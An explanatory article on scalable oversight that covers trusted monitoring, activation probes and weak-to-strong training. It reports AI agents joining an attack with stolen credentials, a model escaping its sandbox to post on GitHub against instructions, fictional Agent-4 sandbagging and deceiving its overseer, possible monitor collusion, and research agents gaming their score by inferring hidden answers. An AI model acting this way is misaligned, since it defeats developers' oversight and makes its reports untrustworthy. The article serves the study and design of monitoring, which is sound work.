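# Using older, trusted AI models to oversee newer ones

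## Why an older model might oversee a newer one

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new and more capable ones every few months. Each new model needs training, testing and supervision, and a developer can give part of that work to an older model that it has already tested, released and observed in use. The older model, the *overseer*, labels, reviews or inspects the work of the newer and usually more capable model, the *successor*. An overseer is *trusted* if its developer judges, from tests and experience, that it is very unlikely to deliberately work against those who oversee it. Using an older model in this way is one approach to scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research concerned with supervising systems whose work people cannot fully check themselves.

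Overseeing AI is difficult partly because there is so much to read. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers later spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) puts their total length at roughly 10,000 novels. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used about $400,000 of computing credits. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, another made up differences between two datasets, and together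 the agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. Wijk and colleagues thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but that nobody could have done the job in six days without AI.

Choosing GPT-5.6 Sol raised a further problem because the same model had taken part in the incident. One analysis agent described an intruder's use of stolen credentials without making clear that it was malicious. An AI agent that reviewed this account suggested it might have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the intruders' message board had approved the act. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out.

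An older model with a good record would ease that worry, but it would probably be worse at the analysis. In *Bruce W. Lee's Shortform*, Lee expects that a trusted AI will often be less capable than the frontier system it audits, and suggests that many copies may have to work together to compensate. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the older model has to do and how much of its successor it can understand.

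### What an overseer can examine

The most obvious evidence about a model is its behavior, such as the answers it gives, the code it writes, and the commands it runs. Two other kinds of evidence matter as much for oversight.

An overseer can read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes as it works through a problem. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can carry a line of reasoning only so far in a single step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result, takes that text back in as input, and continues from there. The text is an incomplete record because the model doesn't write down some of the work it does within each step. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes limits at every stage from internal computation to written reasoning to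 an outside monitor. The text may leave out what drove the answer, and a monitor may misread even a complete text.

The other kind of evidence comes from inside the network. As a language model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called *activations*. A *representation* is the way the model encodes a concept or an input in those numbers. For example, a particular pattern across the list might be strong when a sentence is in French and weak otherwise.

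A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one such property. To build one, researchers collect examples that they have already sorted (French and not French, honest and dishonest), record the model's activations on each, and fit a formula that separates the two groups. The simplest version computes a score

s = w · a + b

where a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply the lists entry by entry and add up the results". A score above some threshold raises a flag. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) gives a practical case. Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating the scoring system instead of doing the task. The company found an internal signal that accompanies it and built probes that detect the signal in real time.

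### Three jobs for the older model

An older model can label training answers as right or wrong, or harmful or harmless, and the developer then trains the successor on those labels. The two models only need to share the same questions and the same set of labels. The labeling doesn't depend on the successor's internals and can be finished before the successor exists. The quality of the labels limits this method, although under some conditions a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalization. If the older model has to grade answers the successor has written, it also needs to understand them.

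An older model can review a successor's behaviour by reading what it did, and often its chain of thought, and flagging anything suspicious for a person to check. The two models need a common language, and the reviewer needs enough skill and context to recognise a problem. It does not need to match the successor at everything. For example, a reviewer can notice that an agent is using stolen credentials even if it could not carry out the break-in itself.

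Detectors are the most demanding case, because researchers build each probe on a particular model, and the weights w in the formula above work only on activations with the same encoding. A developer can reuse an old probe only if the successor represents the concept in the same way or there is a known translation between the two encodings. Otherwise the developer has to train a new probe on labelled examples run through the successor, and these may be scarce if the behaviour is rare.

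Companies already use both detectors and reviewers, though not necessarily with an older model in the role. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of papers from January 2026, describes two deployed systems that use activation probes to guard frontier models against misuse by customers, not to catch misbehaviour by the model. By October of that year, probes were also being used to look for misbehaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the bottom layer of OpenAI's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

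### What changes between generations

Developers train a language model in stages. *Pretraining* starts from a network with random settings and adjusts them until the network predicts text well. *Post-training* trains this base model further to follow instructions, solve problems or act as an agent. A new generation may come from a new pretraining run, perhaps with a different architecture, or from more training of an existing base model.

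How closely two models' internals match depends heavily on whether they share a base model. There is no particular reason to expect two networks with different random starting points to encode a concept in the same way. Further training of one base model starts from a shared encoding, though that encoding may then shift, which is known as *representation drift*. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports both cases. Probes moved between networks with different random starting points did no better than chance in all six pairs tested. Probes kept on a single network while its training continued fell to near chance within 1,500 steps. Part of that second loss was a change of coordinates. If the new activations are the old ones rotated, so that a′ = Ra, the probe's old weights w no longer give the right score, but rotating the weights too restores it exactly, since Rw · Ra = w · a. Rotation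 alone recovered about half of the drift.

Drift is sometimes less severe. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that forecast how well a model will do on benchmark tasks. A probe trained at step 200,000 of a pretraining run still scored an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A probe that worked by adjusting the model's own weights became less accurate as those weights changed, while one that read the model's representations remained useful.

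Post-training seems to disturb probes even less, at least in one respect. *Represented but misread* (2026) used probes to test six families of models, before and after post-training, for information about who had written a text. At the positions where the model was reading the text, the probes changed little. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes decoded the information less well after post-training in four of the six families, on at least one collection of texts. An old detector is therefore most likely to work when the old and new models share a base model, and even then it matters which position the detector reads. All of these comparisons are between closely related models. A successor with a new architecture might produce activation lists of a different length, in which case the old probe could not run at all.

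Internal representations can change between generations, but the most familiar change is in capability. *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026), a commentary on a release by Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.7 on the 2026 USAMO, the United States' national mathematics olympiad, while the company's previous generation scored 69.3. An overseer from the previous generation would sometimes have to grade proofs for problems that it could not solve. It might still grade some of them well, since checking a proof is often easier than finding one, but its verdicts would deserve less confidence on the problems where the successor was more capable.

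The way a model expresses its reasoning can change too. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", a design that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes anything down. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) explains that part of the reasoning then never appears in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. In support, he said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023 (quoted in Hashim). If so, Astra still has to write out much of its reasoning. Several experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might follow its example and take the technique further.

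The way models express themselves can also drift without any change of architecture. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote to each other in long strings of capitals joined by underscores, and they gave ordinary words private meanings. For example, they called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer to its task by a route that it expected the scorer to reject. Although the words are English, Wijk and colleagues found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. It called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they scale.

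Knowledge of the world is the easiest change to overlook. An older model's training data usually stops at an earlier date. The olympiad, for example, took place in March 2026, after the training data for Claude Opus 4.8 had ended, so that model cannot have memorised the solutions, but a later model might have. If Opus 4.8 had to judge whether its successor had worked out a proof or recalled one, it would have no memory of the published solution to compare it with. Developers can fill this gap by giving the overseer documents or a search tool, but they can't fill a gap in skill that way.

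These changes can happen separately, and they affect oversight in different ways. If a successor encodes everything differently but still writes plain English, an old probe would stop working on it, but a reviewer would be unaffected. If the successor reasons without writing its reasoning down, the reviewer could fail while the probe still works, provided that the activations keep their old form. An older model that lacks either knowledge or skill will produce bad labels and bad reviews, and it can be hard to tell from the outside which one is missing.

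### An illustration: AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) describes several of these changes happening quickly, one model after another. It is a forecast told as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of the company's research. As a scenario, it provides no evidence about how real models behave. Kokotajlo and colleagues present it as their best guess at one of many possible futures. They have since explained that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median dates were later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median forecast for a superhuman coder by a year and a half.

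In the story, OpenBrain has the weaker Agent-2 help supervise Agent-3, because people can't read Agent-3's reasoning directly and need several days to check what it does in one. An ordinary model can carry its reasoning from one step to the next only through the tokens it writes. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each one holds log₂(100,000), or about 16.6, bits of information. Agent-3 instead uses "neuralese", which feeds the network's internal lists of numbers back into its early layers and could carry more than 1,000 times as much. To follow this reasoning, people have to ask the model for a translation or study the numbers with limited tools.

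In the story, Agent-4 follows in September 2027, making Agent-3 the older model. Copies of both models evaluate Agent-4's behaviour, and the evaluations feed into its training. Agent-3 monitors review every line of code, and probes check the activations for signs of deception. But Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's reasoning, because Agent-4's internal language is "as alien and incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to humans". Agent-4 is also more capable and has learned what looks good to its overseer. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and shares its pretraining, so further training alone creates the gap between them. The next model, Agent-5, is to have a substantially different architecture.

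Even so, the weaker overseer does find warning signs. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when researchers add random noise to its network, which suggests that Agent-4 had been holding back. The probes also keep flagging topics such as deception and AI takeover. But the overseer cannot provide proof. The probes are prone to false alarms, each anomaly has an innocent explanation, and the company's leaders hesitate to stop work because of circumstantial evidence while a rival is two months behind.

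Much of this depends on neuralese. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues knew of no leading company that had used it in a frontier model. They acknowledged that the first AIs to automate AI research might still reason in mostly faithful English, and wrote that this would make misalignment much easier to notice and the overall story more hopeful.

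## What trusted means and what a review can show

Developers can't observe a model's intentions directly, so they rely on other evidence when they call an older model trusted. They usually cite tests suggesting that the model is too weak to deceive them without getting caught, its record in real use, and the fact that its weights (the numbers it learned in training) no longer change. This is real evidence, but it supports less than it seems to when the model oversees a successor.

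### The grounds for trust

An advantage of the argument from weakness is that it doesn't require knowing the model's goals. Those goals matter much less if the model can't plan a deception, carry it out over many steps and keep it out of its written reasoning. Developers can test this by giving a model a hidden task alongside an open one and checking whether it completes the hidden task unnoticed. A model that keeps failing, even when researchers try to help it succeed, is probably not hiding much.

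A review can only cover the situations researchers think to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox that confined it, then posted on GitHub. After incidents like this, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. An older model could also face situations its tests didn't cover, for instance if its developer gives it much longer records to read or has many copies work together.

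Reviewing is also easier to sabotage than most work. A model that wants to hide a flaw in a large program has to write code that passes inspection, while a reviewer can let a flaw through just by giving it a low suspicion score. The reviewer would still need to recognise which records to let through, and do so consistently. But evidence that a model is bad at elaborate deception is weaker evidence that it would fail at this simpler kind, so developers would need to test the model in the reviewing job itself.

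The argument from a model's record is partly statistical. If a model's true rate of serious failure is p, the chance that it handles n independent tasks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after a million tasks without a serious failure, a developer can be about 95% confident that the model's failure rate is below three in a million. That is a strong result, but it assumes that somebody would have noticed every failure and that future tasks will resemble past ones. A model that has spent a year answering questions and writing code may have no record of judging a more capable model.

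A model can also have a clean record because it is weak. According to OpenAI, its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox. On the GitHub task they were less persistent, found no way out and gave up. They behaved better, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to respect for the rules. To the extent that weakness explains the record, the record and the tests measure the same thing, and a developer shouldn't count them as two independent reasons for trust.

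Freezing a model's weights keeps the earlier evidence about it from going out of date on its own. A model still in training may behave differently next week, while a frozen one will respond to the same input in the same way, apart from some randomness in how it picks words. But an overseer's input is its successor's work, which changes with every generation, and the software around the overseer changes too. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a pre-release check that ran into this problem. The company took typical user conversations with the older GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It called the estimates imperfect, partly because both user traffic and its own processing pipelines drift over time. Freezing a model's weights prevents neither kind of drift. It also means that the overseer has no information about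 its successor except what developers give it.

### Intentions and competence

These arguments are all about whether a model would deliberately mislead its developers. A model could satisfy all of them and still be a poor reviewer. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, separates the two questions. It lists claims about monitoring that independent evaluators could test from inside an AI company. The coverage claim is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally. The capability claim is that they would detect a "rogue internal deployment", roughly a model running inside the company but outside its control. The claim that the monitors are trusted is separate and needs its own evidence.

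Dishonesty is easy to confuse with incompetence, because either can lead a reviewer to give a harmful record a low suspicion score. Background documents, clearer instructions or more training might help a reviewer that misunderstood the record, but they would not help with one that understood it and gave it a low score anyway. The pattern of errors gives some evidence of which problem a reviewer has. An incompetent reviewer should miss difficult cases whichever model produced them, whereas one that is protecting its successor should do worse on the successor's misconduct than on equally difficult cases from other models. The developer can make this comparison only if it already knows which records were harmful.

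Skill at reviewing depends on more than a model's size or generation. *Training Deliberative Monitors for Black-Box Scheming Detection* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model with public weights, to detect scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The trained model detected scheming better than three small commercial models that were only prompted, and better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a former Google flagship. This suggests that a developer could train an older model to be a better overseer. But the training would change the model's weights, so the developer would have to re-collect at least some of the evidence that it can be trusted.

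### Reading a million records

*Trusted monitoring* is the usual name for using a trusted model as the reviewer. The older model scores how suspicious each record of the newer model's work looks, and people read the highest-scoring records.

Even a good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a successor produces 1,000,000 records, of which 100 are harmful. The reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so a person checking these alarms would find about one real case in every 112.

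Now suppose the successor's methods gradually become harder for the reviewer to interpret, and the detection rate falls to 60% while the false alarm rate stays the same.

| | Detection at 90% | Detection at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total alarms | 10,089 | 10,059 |
| Missed harmful records | 10 | 40 |

The number of missed cases has quadrupled, but the queue is only 30 alarms shorter, a change of 0.3%. Nobody would notice the difference, because chance alone would typically change the number of false alarms by about 100 from one million records to the next. If the developer instead sends people a fixed number of top-scoring records, the length of the queue can't change.

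People who investigated every alarm would at least see the true ones fall from 90 to 60. They still wouldn't know why, because what they observe is a product:

true alarms = harmful records × detection rate

Sixty true alarms could come from 100 harmful records and a reviewer that catches 60% of them, or from about 67 harmful records and a reviewer as good as before. The second explanation would mean that the successor has become safer, and a developer that has just put a lot of work into making it safer might be tempted to accept it.

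Searching for the missed cases directly is slow. After the drift, the reviewer leaves about 990,000 records unflagged, and 40 of them are missed cases, or roughly one in 25,000. Someone who read a thousand of those records at random would have about a 4% chance of finding one.

Measuring the detection rate separately, on cases with known answers, is much more efficient. If the developer mixes in 100 records known to be harmful, a reviewer with 90% detection should catch about 90 and one with 60% detection about 60. Chance would typically shift either figure by only three to five, so the two are easy to tell apart. The known cases must be fresh. If they all come from earlier models' misbehaviour, they test how well the reviewer detects misbehaviour by those models, and its score could stay at 90% for years while detection on the successor got steadily worse.

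Good new test cases are hard to find. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts built to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. In October 2026 OpenAI also listed tests on recorded incidents and audits of its current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are real, but they involve past models. A synthetic attack can be new, though the successor might not misbehave in the way the attack's author imagined. Current traffic is both real and new, but nobody knows in advance which parts of it are harmful, so auditors face the search described above.

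Replaying past situations partly gets round this problem. After pausing its long-running model, OpenAI put it back into a small set of internal environments where it had misbehaved, this time with a new monitor watching. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It didn't give rates, and it noted that a replay will not always reproduce the misbehaviour, because of randomness and imperfect copying of the environment. The severity judgements are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the outcome was minor, but what the model tried to do was more serious.

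### How developers review their own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of how it monitors its own coding agents (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). A monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking examined the agents' actions and internal reasoning after each session and passed suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of records and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by the company's own tests, and none at the highest level. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic and that the more serious cases went to human review within 30 minutes. Most of the misbehaviour it found came from agents that were too eager to finish a task, including some that tried to upload files to the public internet. It had not found any sabotage or scheming.

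A thousand alerts from tens of millions of records is fewer than one in 10,000, so at that level of severity OpenAI's reviewer raised far fewer false alarms than the 1% in the example above. People could plausibly read all the alerts. However, a low alarm rate can mean that the reviewer is precise or that the threshold is high, and a high threshold lets more harmful records through. The evidence on missed cases was thin. The reviewer had flagged every case that employees reported independently, which is a good sign, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison would not include cases too subtle for both them and the reviewer.

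Coverage also depends on what a company counts. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, looked at OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 99.2% of the traffic from internal agents running on Codex, the company's coding tool, was eligible for monitoring, which is close to OpenAI's own figure for coding. Across all agent traffic from the company's strongest models, they estimated between 75% and 94%. If harmful records were spread evenly over that traffic, a reviewer that caught 90% of the harmful records it read would catch between 68% and 85% of the total.

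The system has since grown, partly in response to incidents. In July OpenAI described a monitor for its long-running model that follows the whole run as it happens, because a series of steps can be harmful together even if each one looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. A review that starts after the session ends can help people respond to harm but can't prevent it.

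The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to expand its monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses in which models had access to tools. The new system works in layers, beginning with probes that check every token a model produces. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. It estimated that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

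OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, presents monitoring as one safeguard alongside sandboxing, alignment training and safeguards that block harmful actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes three ways to find out how a model behaves, which are monitoring, fixed tests and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and discusses the shortcomings of each. OpenAI has also invited outside organisations to check its monitors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

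### Are the reviewers older?

Reviewers are mostly not older than the models they oversee, at least where developers have disclosed which model does the reviewing. In March OpenAI said that it monitored its coding agents with its most powerful models, the newest of which was then GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its reviewer was at least as new as the agents. monika_j and Hobbhahn write that AI companies often build their monitors from their own internal models.

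A scheming model might not report a copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the March system agreed that this was a concern and that the company needed to watch for collusion, but thought using the strongest models was still better for now. Most of the misbehaviour they had seen came from agents fixated on completing a task, and a capable reviewer has no particular reason to cover for that. The researcher added that several monitors read each record, including some older models, so OpenAI uses older models for a second opinion.

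This is a reasonable choice if the main danger is that a reviewer will overlook something. It is a worse choice if models begin to protect each other, and the monitoring might not reveal it. Developers have little financial reason to switch to older models, since these aren't always cheaper to run. GPT-4, for example, cost more per token than the later GPT-5 models. A small version of the newest model would be cheaper, but companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, so it might inherit the flaws it was supposed to detect.

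### Using AI to investigate an incident

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case of outsiders relying on AI to read other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice because the first sets of data had limitations. They had the transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, according to Albergotti's account in Semafor. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and, for some of the sorting, GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model from the same family.

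Neither of these models had a long record. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out on 9 July, in the same week as the activity the investigators examined, so the models they used had been public for less than two months. About 95% of that activity came from a different model, which OpenAI had never released and which it shut down and encrypted after the incident. The investigators could read what that model had written but could not question it or rerun it to see whether it would behave the same way.

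Some of the analysis agents' mistakes, such as the overlooked data and the invented differences between datasets, were failures of competence, and someone with access to the data could show they were wrong. The bland description of the stolen credentials is harder to classify, because the agent had the facts and left out what made them serious. In that case, the extra layer of AI review made the account less accurate. Two models from the same family may share a lenient view of such behaviour, which would mislead people without any intention to deceive.

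Albergotti concluded that defending against AI with more AI had been tested in the real world and "came up short". This fairly describes how much the investigators could rely on their tools, but it is less well supported as a judgement of older, trusted overseers, because the investigators did not use one. They also had no set of cases with known answers for measuring how often their agents were wrong. They recognised that the account of the credentials was misleading, but they did not have time to check every account that closely.

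## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels

An older model can first influence its successor by labeling the data that the successor will train on. Most experiments since 2023 have found that the stronger new model outperforms the older one, a result called weak-to-strong generalization, even though it could learn the older model's mistakes along with its correct answers and end up no better. The gain varies a lot and has been smallest on the tasks that most resemble a developer's real ones.

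### The basic experiment

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future AI. The small model is the *teacher* and the large one the *student*, and the experiment goes like this:

1. Take a set of questions with known answers and train the teacher on half of them.
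2. Have the teacher label the other half. Its labels are usually probabilities, such as a 0.8 chance that a statement is true.
3. Train the student on the teacher's labels, without showing it the correct ones.
4. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the *ceiling*, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

All three models then take the same test, and the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

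PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of the test right, the ceiling model 80% and the student 74%. The PGR is (74 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.7, so the student has closed 70% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling model. A student that copied its teacher exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0, and one that did worse would have a negative PGR.

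A student with a high PGR can still be unreliable. The student in this example gets 26% of the questions wrong. PGR is also sensitive to measurement error when the two models' scores are close. If the teacher scored 78% and the ceiling were 80%, an error of one percentage point in measuring the student would shift the PGR by 0.5. Neighbouring generations of a model may well be that close on some tasks.

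Burns and colleagues had reason to expect a positive result, because a model that has read an enormous amount of text may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones. If so, the teacher only has to convey which task the model should do. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives this idea some support. Yao and colleagues tested hundreds of versions of language models saved at different points in pretraining, and found that weak-to-strong generalization is absent early on and then appears fairly abruptly.

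### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

The models in the OpenAI experiments all had GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. In the most extreme pairings, a teacher roughly at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model, labelled data for GPT-4. The results varied by task.

On 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, the PGR was above 0.2 even with very weak teachers. It rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, and was often above 0.5 for the largest students.

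Results were more mixed on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move. The PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers. It could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were similar in size, but for any given teacher it was lower with larger students.

The worst results came from *reward modelling*. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. On the data OpenAI had used for ChatGPT's reward models, Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, and almost never more than a fifth, even when the two models were fairly close. Developers might really use an older model to judge chatbot answers, so this result deserves more weight than the success on language questions.

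The basic effect also appears outside OpenAI's private models. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, trained Llama 3 8B on labels from Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model one-sixteenth its size. The PGR was positive on all 21 language datasets with a gap to measure.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain training rewards the student for matching the teacher even where the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to correct this by adding a *confidence loss*, a term that also rewards the student for sticking to its own answers:

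loss = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own answer, rounded)

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly predicted probabilities fit a target. "Rounded" means the student's probability becomes 0 or 1. α is the weight on the student's own answer. For the largest students, it rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student was trained only on the teacher's labels at first and more on its own answers later.

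The formula is equivalent to training the student on a blend of the teacher's answer and the student's own rounded answer. Suppose the teacher gives a statement a 0.6 probability of being true and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. With α at 0.75, the blended target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15. Training on this target moves the student's probability slightly further from the teacher's, whereas plain training would have raised it towards 0.6.

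On the language tasks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. EleutherAI tried the same idea with its much smaller pair of models and got better results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but this is only weak evidence of a real improvement (p = 0.135 on one test and 0.079 on another).

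The confidence loss is harder to use for oversight when harmful records are rare. OpenAI set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of the student's answers in each batch became "true". This suited the experiments because "true" was the correct answer half the time. In a collection where perhaps one record in 10,000 is harmful, the same rule would mark half the records as harmful. A developer could use a different proportion, but would need a decent estimate of how common the harm was. Burns and colleagues also had poor results with confidence losses on heavily unbalanced data.

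They also tried putting two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest. The smallest model labelled examples for the next one up, which then labelled a fresh set for the next, up to the largest. This worked well for chess, where small gaps between models had given much better results than large ones. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where the PGR had not fallen as the gap widened. A chain of progressively stronger overseers is therefore not a general solution.

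### Why the tasks differed

Burns and colleagues said they couldn't explain the difference between language tasks and reward modelling. Their best guess involved *salience*, which is roughly how readily the student already picks out the concept it is supposed to learn.

Language questions were probably easy in this sense. On many of them, the largest models did about as well after reading five solved examples as after full training, so the relevant knowledge was easy to elicit. The models' pretraining data also included chess games by fairly strong players, but the moves in those games were often not the best ones. In some cases, a large student trained on a very weak teacher's labels solved fewer chess puzzles than the same model with no puzzle training.

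The researchers found more direct evidence by trying to make the concept more salient to the student. Before the reward-modelling experiment, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations, without the information about which answers people preferred. This raised the PGR by about 0.1 to 0.2. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, which is comparable with the other tasks. They could find that moment only by checking against correct answers, so the second result shows what might be possible but doesn't provide a usable method.

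### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents were responsible for finding better methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a model eight times larger and from a later generation. In the main task, a version of reward modelling, the student had to pick the better of two chat answers.

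Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace and a vague suggestion about where to begin, such as interpretability or reweighting the training data. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a common forum. They had no access to the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a server and get a PGR back. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000.

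The comparison favoured the agents, who worked several times as many hours as two people could in a week. When the researchers didn't give them separate starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the project, reports that they still reached almost triple the human score. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, because they no longer ran quick, small tests before committing to a long experiment.

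The technical report describes five of the methods the agents found:

| Method | How it works | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe with evolutionary search | Favours labels that agree with a probe on the student's activations, then keeps random changes that make the student's choices confident and independent of the order of the two answers | 0.93 |
| EM posterior | Estimates how often the teacher is wrong on each kind of example and corrects its labels | 0.78 |
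| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the data where the teacher's labels best fit the student's own grouping of similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Trains first on the labels the teacher is surest of, then more gently on all of them | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Softens the labels on examples from which the student seems to learn little | 0.62 |

These methods all treat the teacher's labels as evidence of varying quality, and most of them use the student to judge that quality. The EM posterior method does so explicitly. Suppose that on a certain kind of example the teacher votes for answer A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when it isn't. The student, before any training, gives A a 20% chance of being better. If the teacher votes for A, Bayes' rule puts the chance at

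(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

so the method would train the student to lean towards B, against its teacher's vote. Nobody tells the method how reliable the teacher is. It estimates this from the teacher's confidence and from how its labels line up with the student's own leanings, then repeats the estimate as the student improves.

#### Attempts to game the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On the maths task, where the student had to judge whether a solution was right, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest, or worked out some of the hidden answers from small changes in their score.

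Wen, Qiu and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. But even an agent that doesn't cheat will tend to pick methods that happen to suit the test if it can check its score as often as it likes, so the best method would probably score below 0.97 on new questions.

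In a later project, Anthropic had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 search for ways to fix alignment failures. It argued that such work is comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible person, measures whether a fix works. That removes one source of error, but the earlier agents also had an objective score, and it took people to notice that some of them were getting it dishonestly.

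#### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

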